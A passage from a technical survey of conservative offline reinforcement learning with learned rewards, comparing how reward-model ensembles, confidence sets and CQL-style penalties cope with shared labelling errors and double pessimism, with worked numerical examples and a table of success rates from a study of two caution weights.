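from the learned return, where X is the chi-squared divergence between occupancies, σ is the standard deviation of the learned reward under the base policy and ρ is its correlation with the true reward. Liu, Sun and Zheng restate this weight in their own work. It is 0.44σ for ρ = 0.9 and 0.95σ for ρ = 0.3. Unlike CQL's α, it follows from quantities that a developer can estimate. Computing X offline is harder, because it requires predicting which states the new policy will visit.

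### An error that every reward model shares

Reward models trained on the same labels can make the same mistake. They might all fail to detect whether a robot is gripping an object, or all copy a habit of the annotators. The earlier three-action example, in which the logged behaviour earns 0.70, illustrates the effect. The third action's true reward is 0, but three reward models predict 2 on average. The learner subtracts one standard deviation of their predictions from this average and then applies CQL with α = 0.5.

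| Predictions for the third action | Reward after subtraction | Probability of the third action | True return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 2 and 4 | 0.37 | 0.06 | 0.78 |
| 2, 2 and 2 | 2 | 0.21 | 0.67 |

When the models disagree, the subtraction recovers most of the 0.81 return that CQL gets with the correct reward, but it has no effect when they agree. A KL penalty with β = 1 does worse here, with a true return of 0.61.

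A confidence set fails in the same situation. If no function in the class G expresses the true reward, the set might not contain it, and more labels only narrow the set around a wrong answer. If the annotators are wrong, the correct reward may be in G but fit the labels badly, so the algorithm excludes it. The Beta distribution also becomes narrower as votes with the same mistake accumulate.

CROP would avoid the third action in this example if β were above 0.75, but only because the action is rare. It would avoid the action even if the action really earned 2. The correlation ρ in Laidlaw and colleagues' bound can account for a shared error if the developer measures ρ with evidence that does not have the same error. Labels from the original annotators would make ρ look too high. For the gripping robot, a force sensor or a direct inspection of the object would be better evidence.

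### The cost of two kinds of caution

Rare actions often have few labels, so the same action can be penalised both for being rare and for having an uncertain reward. Suppose the third action's true reward is 2 and the other two rewards are still 1 and 0.5. The logged behaviour then has a return of 0.90, and CQL with α = 0.5 and correct rewards has a return of 1.09. If three reward models predict 1, 2 and 3 for the third action, subtracting one standard deviation from their mean lowers its reward to 1.18, and CQL's return falls to 1.00. The second penalty removes almost half of CQL's gain over the logged behaviour, even though the average prediction was correct.

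MCP's two weights, λ₁ for caution about rewards and λ₂ for caution about the environment, show a similar trade-off in practice. Wang and Zhou varied one weight in each row of the next table. The entries are success rates in percent, and the intermediate column gives the best result they found.

| Task | Weight varied | Most cautious | Best intermediate | Least cautious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening a drawer | λ₁ | 94.8 | 99.1 | 86.3 |
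| Opening a drawer | λ₂ | 90.9 | 99.1 | 80.1 |
| Sweeping into a hole | λ₁ | 32.4 | 34.1 | 19.9 |
| Sweeping into a hole | λ₂ | 20.8 | 34.1 | 25.7 |

Too little caution about rewards did more harm than too much on both tasks. The reverse was true of caution about the environment model on the sweeping task. With λ₁ set to zero, MCP made almost no progress on a lever-pulling task. Wang and Zhou see this as evidence that the conservative terms prevent overoptimism. Excessive pessimism is a likelier cause, because with a weight of zero in their objective, the worst-case reward doesn't have to fit the labels at all.

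In STAR's tests, by contrast, the two forms of caution helped more together than either did alone. Softened labels limit the size of the learned rewards, while the conservative Q-function limits which actions enter the targets. None of these studies adds a penalty for uncertain rewards to CQL and varies both the penalty and α. A developer who combines CQL with such a penalty would probably need a smaller α than for CQL alone, and would have to choose α and the penalty's weight without trial runs.
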